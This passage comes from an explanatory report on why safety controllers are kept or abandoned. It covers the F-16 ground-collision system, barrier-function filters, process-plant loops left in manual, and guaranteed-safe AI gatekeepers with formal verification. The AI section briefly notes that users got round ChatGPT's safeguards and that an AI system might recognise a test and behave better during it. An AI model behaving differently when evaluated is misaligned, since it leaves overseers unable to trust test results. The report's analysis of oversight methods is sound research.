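The computer also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, then a straight climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust. The pilot keeps full control as long as this path clears the terrain profile by a set buffer. When the path touches the profile, the computer takes over, and it returns control once the danger has passed. The cart's safety filter uses the same override rule, with full braking instead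 of a pull-up.

Designers measured how early the system acts by how many more seconds the recovery could wait before the aircraft would just scrape the ground. The figures below show why height alone is a poor measure. They are idealised estimates for an aircraft at 250 m/s (about 490 knots) that starts with its wings level and pulls 5 g immediately.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 seconds of waiting | Starting height that leaves 1.5 seconds to spare |
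|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 20 m | 70 m | 90 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 190 m | 400 m |
| 45° | 450 m | 270 m | 720 m |

A fixed minimum height would have to be 720 metres to suit the steepest of these dives, and that would interrupt almost all low flying. Lowering it to 90 metres, which is enough for the shallow dive, would trigger the recovery far too late in the others.

### Measuring what pilots will tolerate

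The 1.5 seconds came from a 1995 experiment that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began a hard recovery when they reached their own limit of comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The anxiety rating helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) calls this interval the nuisance budget.

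Later flight tests approached the limit gradually. Under the plan Skoog describes, the team simulated every run first and left at least four seconds to spare in the early flights. For runs that imitated real accidents, they cut that margin to three seconds, then two, then 1.5, and stopped earlier if the crew became uncomfortable.

The system's three main requirements are in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
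2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last among Auto GCAS's requirements. The first is that the system must not act unless it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. For example, a faulty navigation unit must never cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the equipment it depends on and will not start a recovery if any of it has failed. It also does not interfere during landings and aerial refuelling. The designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some collisions so that it would not cause others or annoy pilots, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this ordering was critical to its acceptance.

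Uber also held back emergency braking to avoid false alarms, but its one-second pause used up distance the car needed to stop. The F-16 system waits only as long as its recovery should still work.

### A switch that pilots can use

Pilots at first put up "fierce resistance" to the F-16's ground-collision system despite its potential to save lives, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation*, a set of US Air Force slides cleared for release in 2017. Development had begun by 1983, more than 30 years before the system entered service, though resistance was not the only cause of the delay. Skoog counted seven preventable accidents and five deaths between the start of his project and 2009. Edwards AFB reports that a pilot and a photographer died in 2001 in an F-16 without the system, and quotes an officer who believed it could have saved them.

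Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The main reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and its choice of manoeuvre, which matched their training. Two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display move towards each other as a recovery approaches, so the pilot is not surprised when it starts. The interviews are limited evidence, because test pilots who had spent time with the system may view it more favourably than a typical squadron would, and because Skoog, who managed the project, was one of the researchers.

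Hobbs and colleagues report that trust increased because pilots could switch the system off and could choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low flying. The second mode gives a pilot on a low-level mission an alternative to switching the system off, much as a setup mode does for a machine operator. According to Edwards AFB, the pilots' checklist also includes checking that the system is on. The Air Force does not appear to have published how often pilots turn it off, so its continued presence in the fleet does not prove that it is always active.

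Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the marks on the display to judge how close to the ground they can fly, or might take more risks because they expect the system to save them. Either habit would offset some of the added safety, even if nobody turned the system off.

### How strong is the assurance?

Auto GCAS is not formally verified. The published accounts describe simulation, flight tests and equipment monitoring, but no mathematical proof that the complete system meets its requirements and no safety integrity level. The Air Force accepted it for service based on analysis and tests, the kind of evidence used to certify controllers, but there is no published certificate against a named safety standard.

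Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Even if those recoveries had been independent samples of real emergencies, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.18%, at 95% confidence. They were planned runs, so they are weaker evidence than that about unusual situations. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a last flight low enough to kick up dust from the desert floor without triggering a needless recovery.

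Lyons and colleagues explain that the designers of the F-16's ground-collision system aimed to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in past accident records. Hobbs and colleagues call this 98% reliability, but a system could work every time it activates and still miss the 2% of accidents that its rules do not cover.

### Lives saved, and who wants it now

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's automatic ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

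The F-16's ground-collision system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to the latest count. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes the figure to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced on 2 December that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Lockheed Martin sells the system, and nobody can be certain that every one of those pilots would otherwise have crashed, though a pilot unconscious in a steep dive almost certainly would have.

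Twelve aircraft in 12 years is about one a year, and more than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016, so few pilots will ever need it. Most would see it act only if it gave a false alarm, which helps explain why the designers worked so hard to prevent false alarms.

The finances are also much better than for British train protection, whose benefits Evans put at 12% of its cost. Skoog forecast a return of $23 for each dollar spent on Auto GCAS, and Air Combat Command cites an estimate of $65 in aircraft alone. Both forecasts come from people involved in making the case for the system, but even a tenth of the lower one would cover the cost. The forecasts are high because a fighter is expensive and most of the system is software that uses sensors and controls the aircraft already has.

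After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, its military asked the US Air Force to speed up installation of the ground-collision system, and the Americans released test software in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says it moved to the F-35 in 2019. The US Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in May 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

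### Control barrier functions on a fighter jet

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until the last moment, then takes over completely. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (March 2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a gentler filter based on control barrier functions. They flew it on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research, and believe this was the first use of such a method on a full-sized aeroplane.

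Their filter, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin h that the aircraft would have along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here β is a positive number that sets how late and how sharply the filter intervenes. With β = 0.1 and h in metres, for example, the pilot has 95% of control at 30 metres, 63% at 10 metres and none at zero. A higher β leaves the pilot more control at any distance above zero but makes the final takeover more abrupt.

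The team completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. They set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet in the altitude test, a vertical boundary in other tests, and limits on g-forces. The pilot tried to break the limits. The guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and on the correct side of the boundary every time, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g.

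Those overshoots show how the guarantee depends on the model. The proof treats the aircraft as a point in still air that responds to commands after a simple delay. The real controls respond in a more complicated way, so a command within the limit still produced a force slightly outside it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin, which would make the filter more conservative, or using a more detailed model, which would make the calculation harder.

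Guardrails was already conservative near the altitude floor, where it began to act relatively far from the limit. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced the bobbing, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control.

These were test flights. The crew knew what the filter would do, the floor was thousands of feet above the ground, and a pilot could disengage the system. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that develops safety software for robots. The flights show that the method can work on a fast aircraft for the length of a test, but not whether squadron pilots would leave it switched on. Nobody has yet measured how many unwanted interventions pilots will tolerate from a filter that starts to share the controls before the last moment.

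## How common abandonment is, and what separates the dropped controllers from the kept

Nobody seems to have measured what share of formally verified or certified controllers are later bypassed, detuned or replaced by their users. The closest large data sets come from refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, where engineers have recorded for three decades how many ordinary controllers the operators leave switched off.

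### Control loops left in manual

Most of these are PID controllers, which hold a temperature, flow or pressure at a target by moving a valve according to the current error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. A plant may have 500 to 5,000 of them. An operator who distrusts one can switch it to manual and set the valve by hand.

In 1993 David Ender, who ran a control company, wrote that a typical plant operated more than 30% of its PID controllers in manual. Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, calls that figure compelling but anecdotal, because plants did not yet have the stored data or the software to check it. Desborough and Miller of Honeywell, a large supplier of control systems, had better data. In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, they classified 26,000 controllers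 from many industries. Nash's company, which sells software for monitoring controllers, later compiled data from 116 of its customers' plants.

| Source | Sample | What counts | Share of controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ender, 1993 | Projects at hundreds of plants | In manual | Over 30% |
| Desborough and Miller, 2002 | 26,000 controllers | In manual, or output stuck at a limit, for over 30% of the time sampled | 36% |
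| Nash, 2020 | 116 plants | Outside the intended mode most of the time | 14% |

The fall from 36% to 14% is probably real in part, since control equipment has improved, but differences in definition exaggerate it. Desborough and Miller's 36% includes some controllers that are meant to be idle, such as one that regulates a bypass flow only at start-up. Nash's measure excludes those, and it also excludes a controller that spends 40% of its time in the wrong mode, though another 5% of the controllers in his data were "occasionally" in the wrong mode. And plants that pay for monitoring software probably look after their controllers better than most. Rice (2026), in *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line*, uses a newer data set from the same company, covering nearly 200 plants. He writes that controllers are often found in the wrong mode, but gives no percentage.

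Operators also disable more sophisticated controllers. In a refinery, model predictive control coordinates many PID controllers and pushes the plant towards its most profitable limits. Desborough and Miller reported that as many as 30% of these systems were inoperative, and that a similar number had almost no effect because operators had set their limits so tightly. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites averages of 86% of the time running in a Shell survey and 77% at ethylene plants. It also reports that 25% of predictive controllers typically fail within months and another 40% within about three years. These figures are hard to reconcile unless plants restart many of the failed systems, or count a controller as running when its limits leave it nothing to do.

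### Which control theories industry uses

In March 2018, the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) polled its members on which control methods had mattered in practice, and 66 of 77 replied. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 91% thought PID control had had a high impact and 62% thought so of predictive control. Only 26% said the same of robust control, a family of methods that guarantee a controller will work despite any error in its model up to a stated size. The committee's newsletter (IFAC, 2019) adds that 35% saw little or no impact from robust control, while nobody said that of PID.

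The survey recorded opinions, which varied a great deal by background, so it is weak evidence that industry avoids methods that come with guarantees. About 36% of members with aerospace experience rated the impact of robust control as high, compared with 9% of those from the process industries. Samad and colleagues think many respondents hadn't heard of successful applications. In aviation, strict demands for assurance favour the simple controller. Samad and colleagues point out that airliners still fly with PID loops whose settings change with flight conditions, at least partly because certifying a newer method takes so long.

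None of these surveys measures how often people abandon verified controllers. An ordinary PID loop has no safety proof, and putting it in manual usually leaves the plant's separate safety interlocks working. A ranking of theories also doesn't show whether firms tried a method and dropped it or never bought it. The German surveys of machine safeguards come closer because they concern certified devices, but their figure of about 27% of machines is an average of experts' guesses. The process-plant data show only that trained staff routinely switch off automation, including automation their employer paid for and wants to keep running.

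### What accident reports leave out

Several of the cases here came to light because people died, which distorts the sample. Suppose workers have bypassed 5% of a company's interlocks, and a machine with a bypassed interlock is 20 times as likely to have an accident. In every 100 machines, the five with bypasses carry as much risk as 100 sound ones, slightly more than the other 95 combined, so about 51% of accidents will involve a bypass. Someone who reads only the accident reports will think that workers bypass half of all interlocks, ten times the true share.

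Accident reports miss most bypasses, because nobody has a reason to investigate a harmless one. They therefore understate how often people bypass controllers, even though they overstate the share of controllers that people abandon. The success stories are biased too, since much of the information about Paris Metro line 14 and the F-16's ground-collision system comes from the companies that sell the technology.

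### The cases side by side

The table compares controllers that someone had put to use. It leaves out network-wide train protection in Britain because the railways never installed it, and Mobileye's following-distance rule because outsiders can't see which numbers companies put into it. "Visible" means that people outside the group that made the change would probably notice it.

| Controller and outcome | Assurance | Needless interventions | Who bears the cost / who gains | Who can switch it off | Removal visible? | Required? |
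|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory door interlocks: often bypassed | Certified | Frequent in setup and fault clearing | Worker / worker and colleagues | Worker | Seldom | By law |
| Bayer's temperature interlock: bypassed | No certificate reported | At every start-up | Operators / operators and neighbours | Operators | Perhaps not to senior managers | By plant rules |
| Train protection at Southall: left off | Analysed and tested | None reported | Train company / passengers | Crew | To the crew and company | Not in 1997 |
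| Volvo's braking on Uber's cars: switched off | Tested | Expected from radar interference | Uber / other road users | Uber | No | No |
| Uber's own emergency braking: detuned | None published | Feared, rate unknown | Uber and riders / other road users | Uber | No | No |
| Waymo's polite driving: detuned | Safety case | Frequent | Waymo and riders / other road users | Waymo | Partly, on the street | Only where traffic law applies |
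| Tesla's full stops: detuned, then restored | None published | At most empty junctions | Driver / people crossing | Tesla, then the driver | Yes | By traffic law |
| Safety zones in two robot cells: kept, one with a smaller zone proposed | Certified | Some, from passers-by | Firm / workers | Firm, after a new risk assessment | Yes | By safety standards |
| Zero-moment-point walking rule: replaced | Calculation on a model | Constant limits on gait | Research team / research team | Research team | Yes | No |
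| Paris line 14 software: kept | Formally verified | None reported | RATP / RATP and passengers | Nobody on board in normal service | Yes | By the buyer |
| F-16 ground-collision system: kept | Analysed and tested | Very rare | Pilot / pilot and air force | Pilot | No published figures | By the buyer |

Eleven hand-picked cases can't settle which feature matters most, especially as several features tend to occur together, but they can rule out overly simple explanations. For instance, the grade of assurance does not separate the dropped controllers from the kept ones well, since users bypassed certified interlocks and kept an F-16 system with no published certificate. In none of these cases did people switch off formally verified software after it entered service. The closest case is the walking rule, which guaranteed a robot's balance only on a simplified model.

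### False alarms

Suppose a machine meets a real hazard once in 100,000 hours of running. Its safety system detects 99% of real hazards but also stops the machine needlessly once every 100 hours. If h is the rate of real hazards, d the share detected and f the rate of false stops, then the share of stops that are real is

dh/(dh + f)

Over 100,000 hours, that means 0.99 real stops and 1,000 false ones, so about one stop in 1,000 is real. Someone who runs the machine for 1,700 hours a year will see 17 false stops a year and wait, on average, 59 years for a real one. Raising detection to 100% would hardly change the ratio. Cutting false stops tenfold would raise the share of real stops to only about one in 100.

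This helps explain why people lose faith in a safety system that works as designed, but it doesn't show that they should remove it. If each false stop takes six minutes, the 1,000 false stops take 100 hours, or 0.1% of the running time. If lost time costs £1,000 an hour, the company pays about £100,000 for each hazard caught. That is good value if the hazard would probably have killed someone, since British officials valued preventing a death at £1.59 million in 2009, but poor value if it would have bruised a hand.

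False alarms could explain why people abandoned the interlocks on factory machines and at Bayer. The F-16's designers put great effort into avoiding them. But false alarms do not explain Southall, where nobody complained of needless braking. They also don't always make people remove a controller. The companies in Fraunhofer IPA's trial had needless stops too, but were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its tests.

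### Output, and who benefits from it

The abandoned controllers differ from the kept ones in whether they interfere with the work. Production pressure can't explain the difference, because nearly every operator wants more output. Bayer was restarting its unit with stocks running low, and Uber was preparing a demonstration, but RATP was under the same pressure running a busy metro and kept its proved software.

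Predictive control is harder to explain this way, because operators disable it even though it increases output. The extra profit goes to the company, not to the operators who deal with the extra trouble. Oil & Gas Journal reports that these systems typically pay for themselves within months, and that operators leave them on as long as they make the plant run more smoothly and don't add work. Boder, a control consultant with long experience, gives similar reasons in *Switching off*. He says operators turn a system off because nobody trained their shift, because it pushes towards limits they don't understand, or because they would rather run the unit themselves.

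The car companies also fit this pattern of split incentives. Waymo and its riders lose time when a car waits, while waiting mostly benefits other people on the street. Split incentives don't explain why workers bypass factory interlocks, though, because the worker who bypasses one is often the person it protects. F-16 pilots are also the people their ground-collision system both interferes with and protects, and they accepted it. But interlocks interfere more often. A machine setter has to deal with one many times a week, for protection against an injury that may never happen, while a pilot may fly for years without the ground-collision system taking over.

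### Small deviations and missing tasks

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and found that engineers had come to accept damage to the booster seals because earlier flights had survived it. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Bayer's operators had likewise opened the feed valve a few degrees early at many start-ups without harm.

A run of trouble-free start-ups is weaker evidence that a bypass is safe than it feels. Suppose a bypass is disastrous at one start-up in 200, when some other step has also gone wrong. The chance of 50 start-ups without a disaster is then 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, so a crew with that record has learned very little about the danger. Boder describes a similar drift in a refinery's predictive controllers, though no accident was involved. Operators tightened one limit after another until the system had no freedom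 left to optimise anything.

Vaughan's account explains how a deviation lasts and spreads better than it explains how it begins. It also doesn't fit Uber, whose engineers deliberately turned off hard braking, or the roboticists who openly replaced the walking rule.

More of the cases began with a specification that left out real tasks. On many of the machines in the 2006 German study, operators had no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. Bayer's heater could not reach the temperature that the interlock required. Waymo's cars had no permitted way round a double-parked truck, and the walking rule did not allow robots to roll over their toes. The controllers that were kept also fit this explanation. The F-16's designers allowed for landing, refuelling and low flying, and RATP specified software for one metro line whose tasks it knew thoroughly.

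Tasks also change after the specification is written. Boder lists a missing constraint among the reasons operators switch off predictive control, and notes that the missing variable may have become important only later. Oil & Gas Journal describes plants where engineers set up the controller to maximise throughput. When demand fell, managers began to care more about operating costs, and the old models and settings no longer suited the work.

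Tasks that the designers overlooked are the best single explanation of the bypasses, but this explanation is also the easiest to apply with hindsight, because an investigator can nearly always find such a task. A fair test would have assessors list the missing tasks before a machine enters service and then count the bypasses a year later. Overlooked tasks also don't explain Southall, where the problem was a lack of qualified drivers.

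Law and visibility seem to affect which kind of abandonment occurs. Workers bypass legally required machine interlocks out of sight, often in minutes. The law is more effective at making a company keep equipment installed, as with Britain's cheaper train protection system, or restore a rule that investigators can watch being broken, as with Tesla's stops. Boder says a plant can make quiet detuning more visible by locking most of the limits, so that operators can turn the predictive controller on or off but cannot tighten the limits until it does nothing. Operators who dislike the controller then have to switch it off, and engineers have to deal with the reason. He says few sites do this, and that it stops good operators from improving the settings.

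### When removal was right

Some of the people who switched controllers off were right to do so. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, says that when operators periodically put a loop in manual, its controller may be performing badly, and that one reason they do it is to calm an unstable response. Landi cites a report that 30% of the PID loops running in automatic increased short-term variability. Putting such a loop in manual may well make the plant steadier. Desborough and Miller also found that many controllers in manual were obsolete or could not run automatically because of a problem in the plant.

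Several of the safety cases also involved a real nuisance, such as the faulty warning system at Southall and the conflicting radars on Uber's cars. The remedies were still unsafe, because people at Bayer, Southall and Uber removed more protection than the problem required and put nothing adequate in its place. The teams that changed the walking rule, by contrast, risked mainly their own machines and could watch the results.

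Nash says operators tend to switch critical or dangerous loops to manual near a limit, and often say they feel safer when they are in control. An experienced operator may know something that the controller's model lacks. But mistakes also do the most harm at these moments, and we can't tell from the share of loops in manual how often the operator's judgement was better.

### Can engineers remove the conservatism?

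If needless interventions drive people to abandon controllers, a less intrusive filter should stay in use longer. One recent result makes it easier to adjust when a filter acts, and another shows that a good enough filter need not reduce performance at all. Both results depend on strong assumptions.

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, start from a known safe set. They measure the margin by shrinking the set around the machine's normal operating point until its edge touches the current state. If the set has to shrink to 70% of its size, the margin h is 0.3. At each control cycle, the filter then requires

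h(next) ≥ (1 − s) × h(now)

where s is a number above 0 and up to 1 that the engineer chooses. With s = 0.2, a margin of 0.3 may fall only to 0.24 in one cycle, so the filter acts early and smoothly. With s = 1, it may fall to zero at once, so the filter acts only at the edge.

Unlike raising the cart's assumed braking, changing s detunes the controller without breaking the guarantee, because the state stays inside the same safe set for every permitted value of s. An engineer can therefore respond to complaints about early intervention without changing any assumption about the world. But a high s leaves less room for error if the model is wrong, and Wabersich and colleagues recommend lower values where measurements are noisy or actuators are slow.

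The team, at the German company Bosch, tested the filter on an electric motor turning at 1,000 rpm. The motor's controller needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the filter took at most 28. In a simulation with ten state variables, the team computed a safe set in about a second, while an older method had not finished after 24 hours. The general method can handle only six or so variables. But the new method assumes that the machine's behaviour is linear (effects add up in proportion to their causes) and that its limits form a convex region, one without dents. These assumptions roughly hold for a motor near a fixed speed but not for a street full of pedestrians. The safe set in the simulation was also somewhat smaller than the largest possible one, so the filter still forbade some safe states.

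*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, considers a filter that has the largest possible safe set and changes a command only if it might take the machine out of that set. The paper proves that a learning system trained and deployed with this filter can do as well in the long run as the best controller that never fails.

The best filtered controller performs exactly as well as the best safe one. It does at least as well because the filter passes every safe command unchanged, so any controller that never fails behaves the same with the filter as without it. It can't do better because everything that comes out of the filter is safe. The proof also assumes that the machine starts in a safe state, that its dynamics and the definition of failure stay fixed, and that rewards are bounded.

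The theorem compares performance with that of the best *safe* controller, and it rules out any further loss from filtering if the main controller has learned to work with the filter. The filter may keep overriding a human operator who has not learned to do so. Safety requirements can still reduce performance, as can worst-case assumptions. If the floor under the cart might be wet, even a perfect filter has to limit the cart to a speed that is safe on a wet floor.

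Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting anything. The car had more than 40 observed variables, too many to compute a perfect filter, so they trained neural networks to approximate one. The first version relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations during training, but fewer than two standard learning methods without a filter. The second version simulated each command followed by a fallback, and allowed the command only if the car ended up in a state known to be safe. It had no violations in five runs of each task, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. This stricter check was possible because the simulated car is always safe when stationary, unlike a balancing robot or an aircraft in flight.

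## High-assurance methods for AI: what they guarantee and what they cost

The safety filters in the previous section kept a motor or a simulated car within limits that engineers could write down. Some AI researchers want to put the same kind of filter around much more capable AI systems, including ones whose inner workings nobody understands. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Testers can miss failures, as when users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. A system might also recognise a test and behave better during it.

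### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

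An imaginary reservoir shows how the parts fit together. An AI system decides every hour how much water to release, and it earns more by holding water back until electricity is expensive. The world model is

next level = current level + inflow − release

where the inflow can be anything from 0 to 0.3 metres of depth per hour. The specification has two limits. The water must never rise above 10 metres, where it would spill over the dam, and the release must never exceed 0.4 metres an hour, which would flood the valley. The verifier acts as a gatekeeper between the AI and the sluices. It passes a release only if both limits hold for every inflow the model allows. Otherwise a simple backup program releases 0.3 metres an hour, so that the level cannot rise.

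Suppose the water stands at 9.8 metres and the AI forecasts an inflow of 0.1 metres.

| Proposed release | Level in an hour if the forecast is right | Highest level the model allows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 9.85 m | 10.05 m | Block |
| 0.15 m | 9.75 m | 9.95 m | Pass |
| 0.5 m | 9.4 m | 9.6 m | Block, because it would flood the valley |

The first release would probably have been harmless, so blocking it is a nuisance intervention. The backup then releases six times as much water as the AI proposed. In return, the owner does not have to trust the AI's forecast or know how the AI made it.

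Here the verifier needs only simple arithmetic. For harder problems, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably safe systems* that the AI supply a proof with each action. Finding a proof can be very difficult, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. An AI system trying to cheat could not get a false theorem past a sound checker, however capable the system was.

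Tegmark and Omohundro would build such checks into hardware. Computer chips would run only programs that came with a proof, and DNA synthesisers would make only sequences that had been proved safe. They expect that most deployed programs would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover a useful method, then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open what kind of system the gatekeeper supervises.

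The strength of the guarantee depends on all three parts. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and think strong guarantees need at least grade 8. But even a perfect proof is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will stay safe in reality with probability at least

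(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the reservoir, suppose the chance that the inflow exceeds the assumed range is one in 100,000 each hour. The guaranteed chance of staying safe is then about 92% over one year and only 42% over ten. The true chance may be much higher, since a brief excess does no harm when the water is low, but the proof does not establish a higher figure. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the model while the system runs, switching to a trusted backup when observations contradict it, and approving the system only for a limited time.

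### ARIA changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple launched the programme, and Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, now directs it. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on methods for providing such guarantees.

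In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the tools themselves.

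ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme then dropped the planned second phase of its industrial demonstrations. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the demonstrations relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which rapid progress had proved false. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This is a serious problem for the original plan because a gatekeeper protects the public only from the systems behind it.

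The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets eight-week cycles for each team. The team spends six weeks building and proving a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA pays for the attacks because a specification may be incomplete and an assumption may fail in use.

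So far the programme has produced mostly mathematics, models and tools still in development. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams designing languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and proofs. One industrial team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes they described and is now testing applications with companies. ARIA has not announced a gatekeeper in routine use, and the programme ends in 2027.

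ARIA changed its plan before operators had any gatekeepers to use, so the episode is evidence about how hard it is to get gatekeepers adopted, but not about whether operators would later switch them off.

### Certified classifiers

Researchers have had narrower guarantees for years. Someone can make an image classifier give the wrong answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A certified classifier is guaranteed to give the same answer for a given picture after any change up to a stated size.

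In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to provide this for large networks with a method called randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives that answer with probability p, no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the lowest fraction p of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, R is 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

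A radius of 0.5 is small. If the change is spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value can shift by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, the 2019 classifier gave a correct answer certified to that radius for 49% of pictures. Without an attack, it was right on 67%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. By 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised the certified figure to 71% by removing the noise with an image-generating model and then applying a much stronger classifier.

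Certification also takes far more computing, because the system can only estimate p by sampling. Cohen and his coauthors ran the network 100,000 times per picture. Fewer runs give a weaker certificate. Even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, 1,000 runs at σ = 0.25 support a radius of only 0.62 at 99.9% confidence, compared with 0.95 for 100,000 runs.

Certified classifiers appear to be rare in commercial products, though nobody seems to have counted them. The buyer would get lower accuracy and need more computing power, and the certificate would not cover fog, an unusual camera angle or a sticker on a road sign. Rather than users growing tired of the guarantee, the rarity suggests that it is poor value for most buyers.

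### The falling cost of proof

Proving that ordinary software is correct need not make it less accurate, but it used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. ARIA gives about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, perhaps because it counts later work. These estimates imply that one person verified only about 340 to 440 lines of code a year.

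CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took six person-years. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Verification could improve security. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, verified components including the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter.

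AI has quickly reduced the labour of formal verification. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal-methods company Galois, describes an early version of Anthropic's coding agent that could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage it. In a 2025 benchmark cited by ARIA, off-the-shelf models turned written specifications into verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification mainstream, partly because a model's mistakes do little harm when a checker rejects every invalid proof. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days, largely without help.

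A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reported that the proofs total about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. This comparison exaggerates the achievement, because length is a poor measure of difficulty and the properties Claude proved are much weaker than those proved for seL4.

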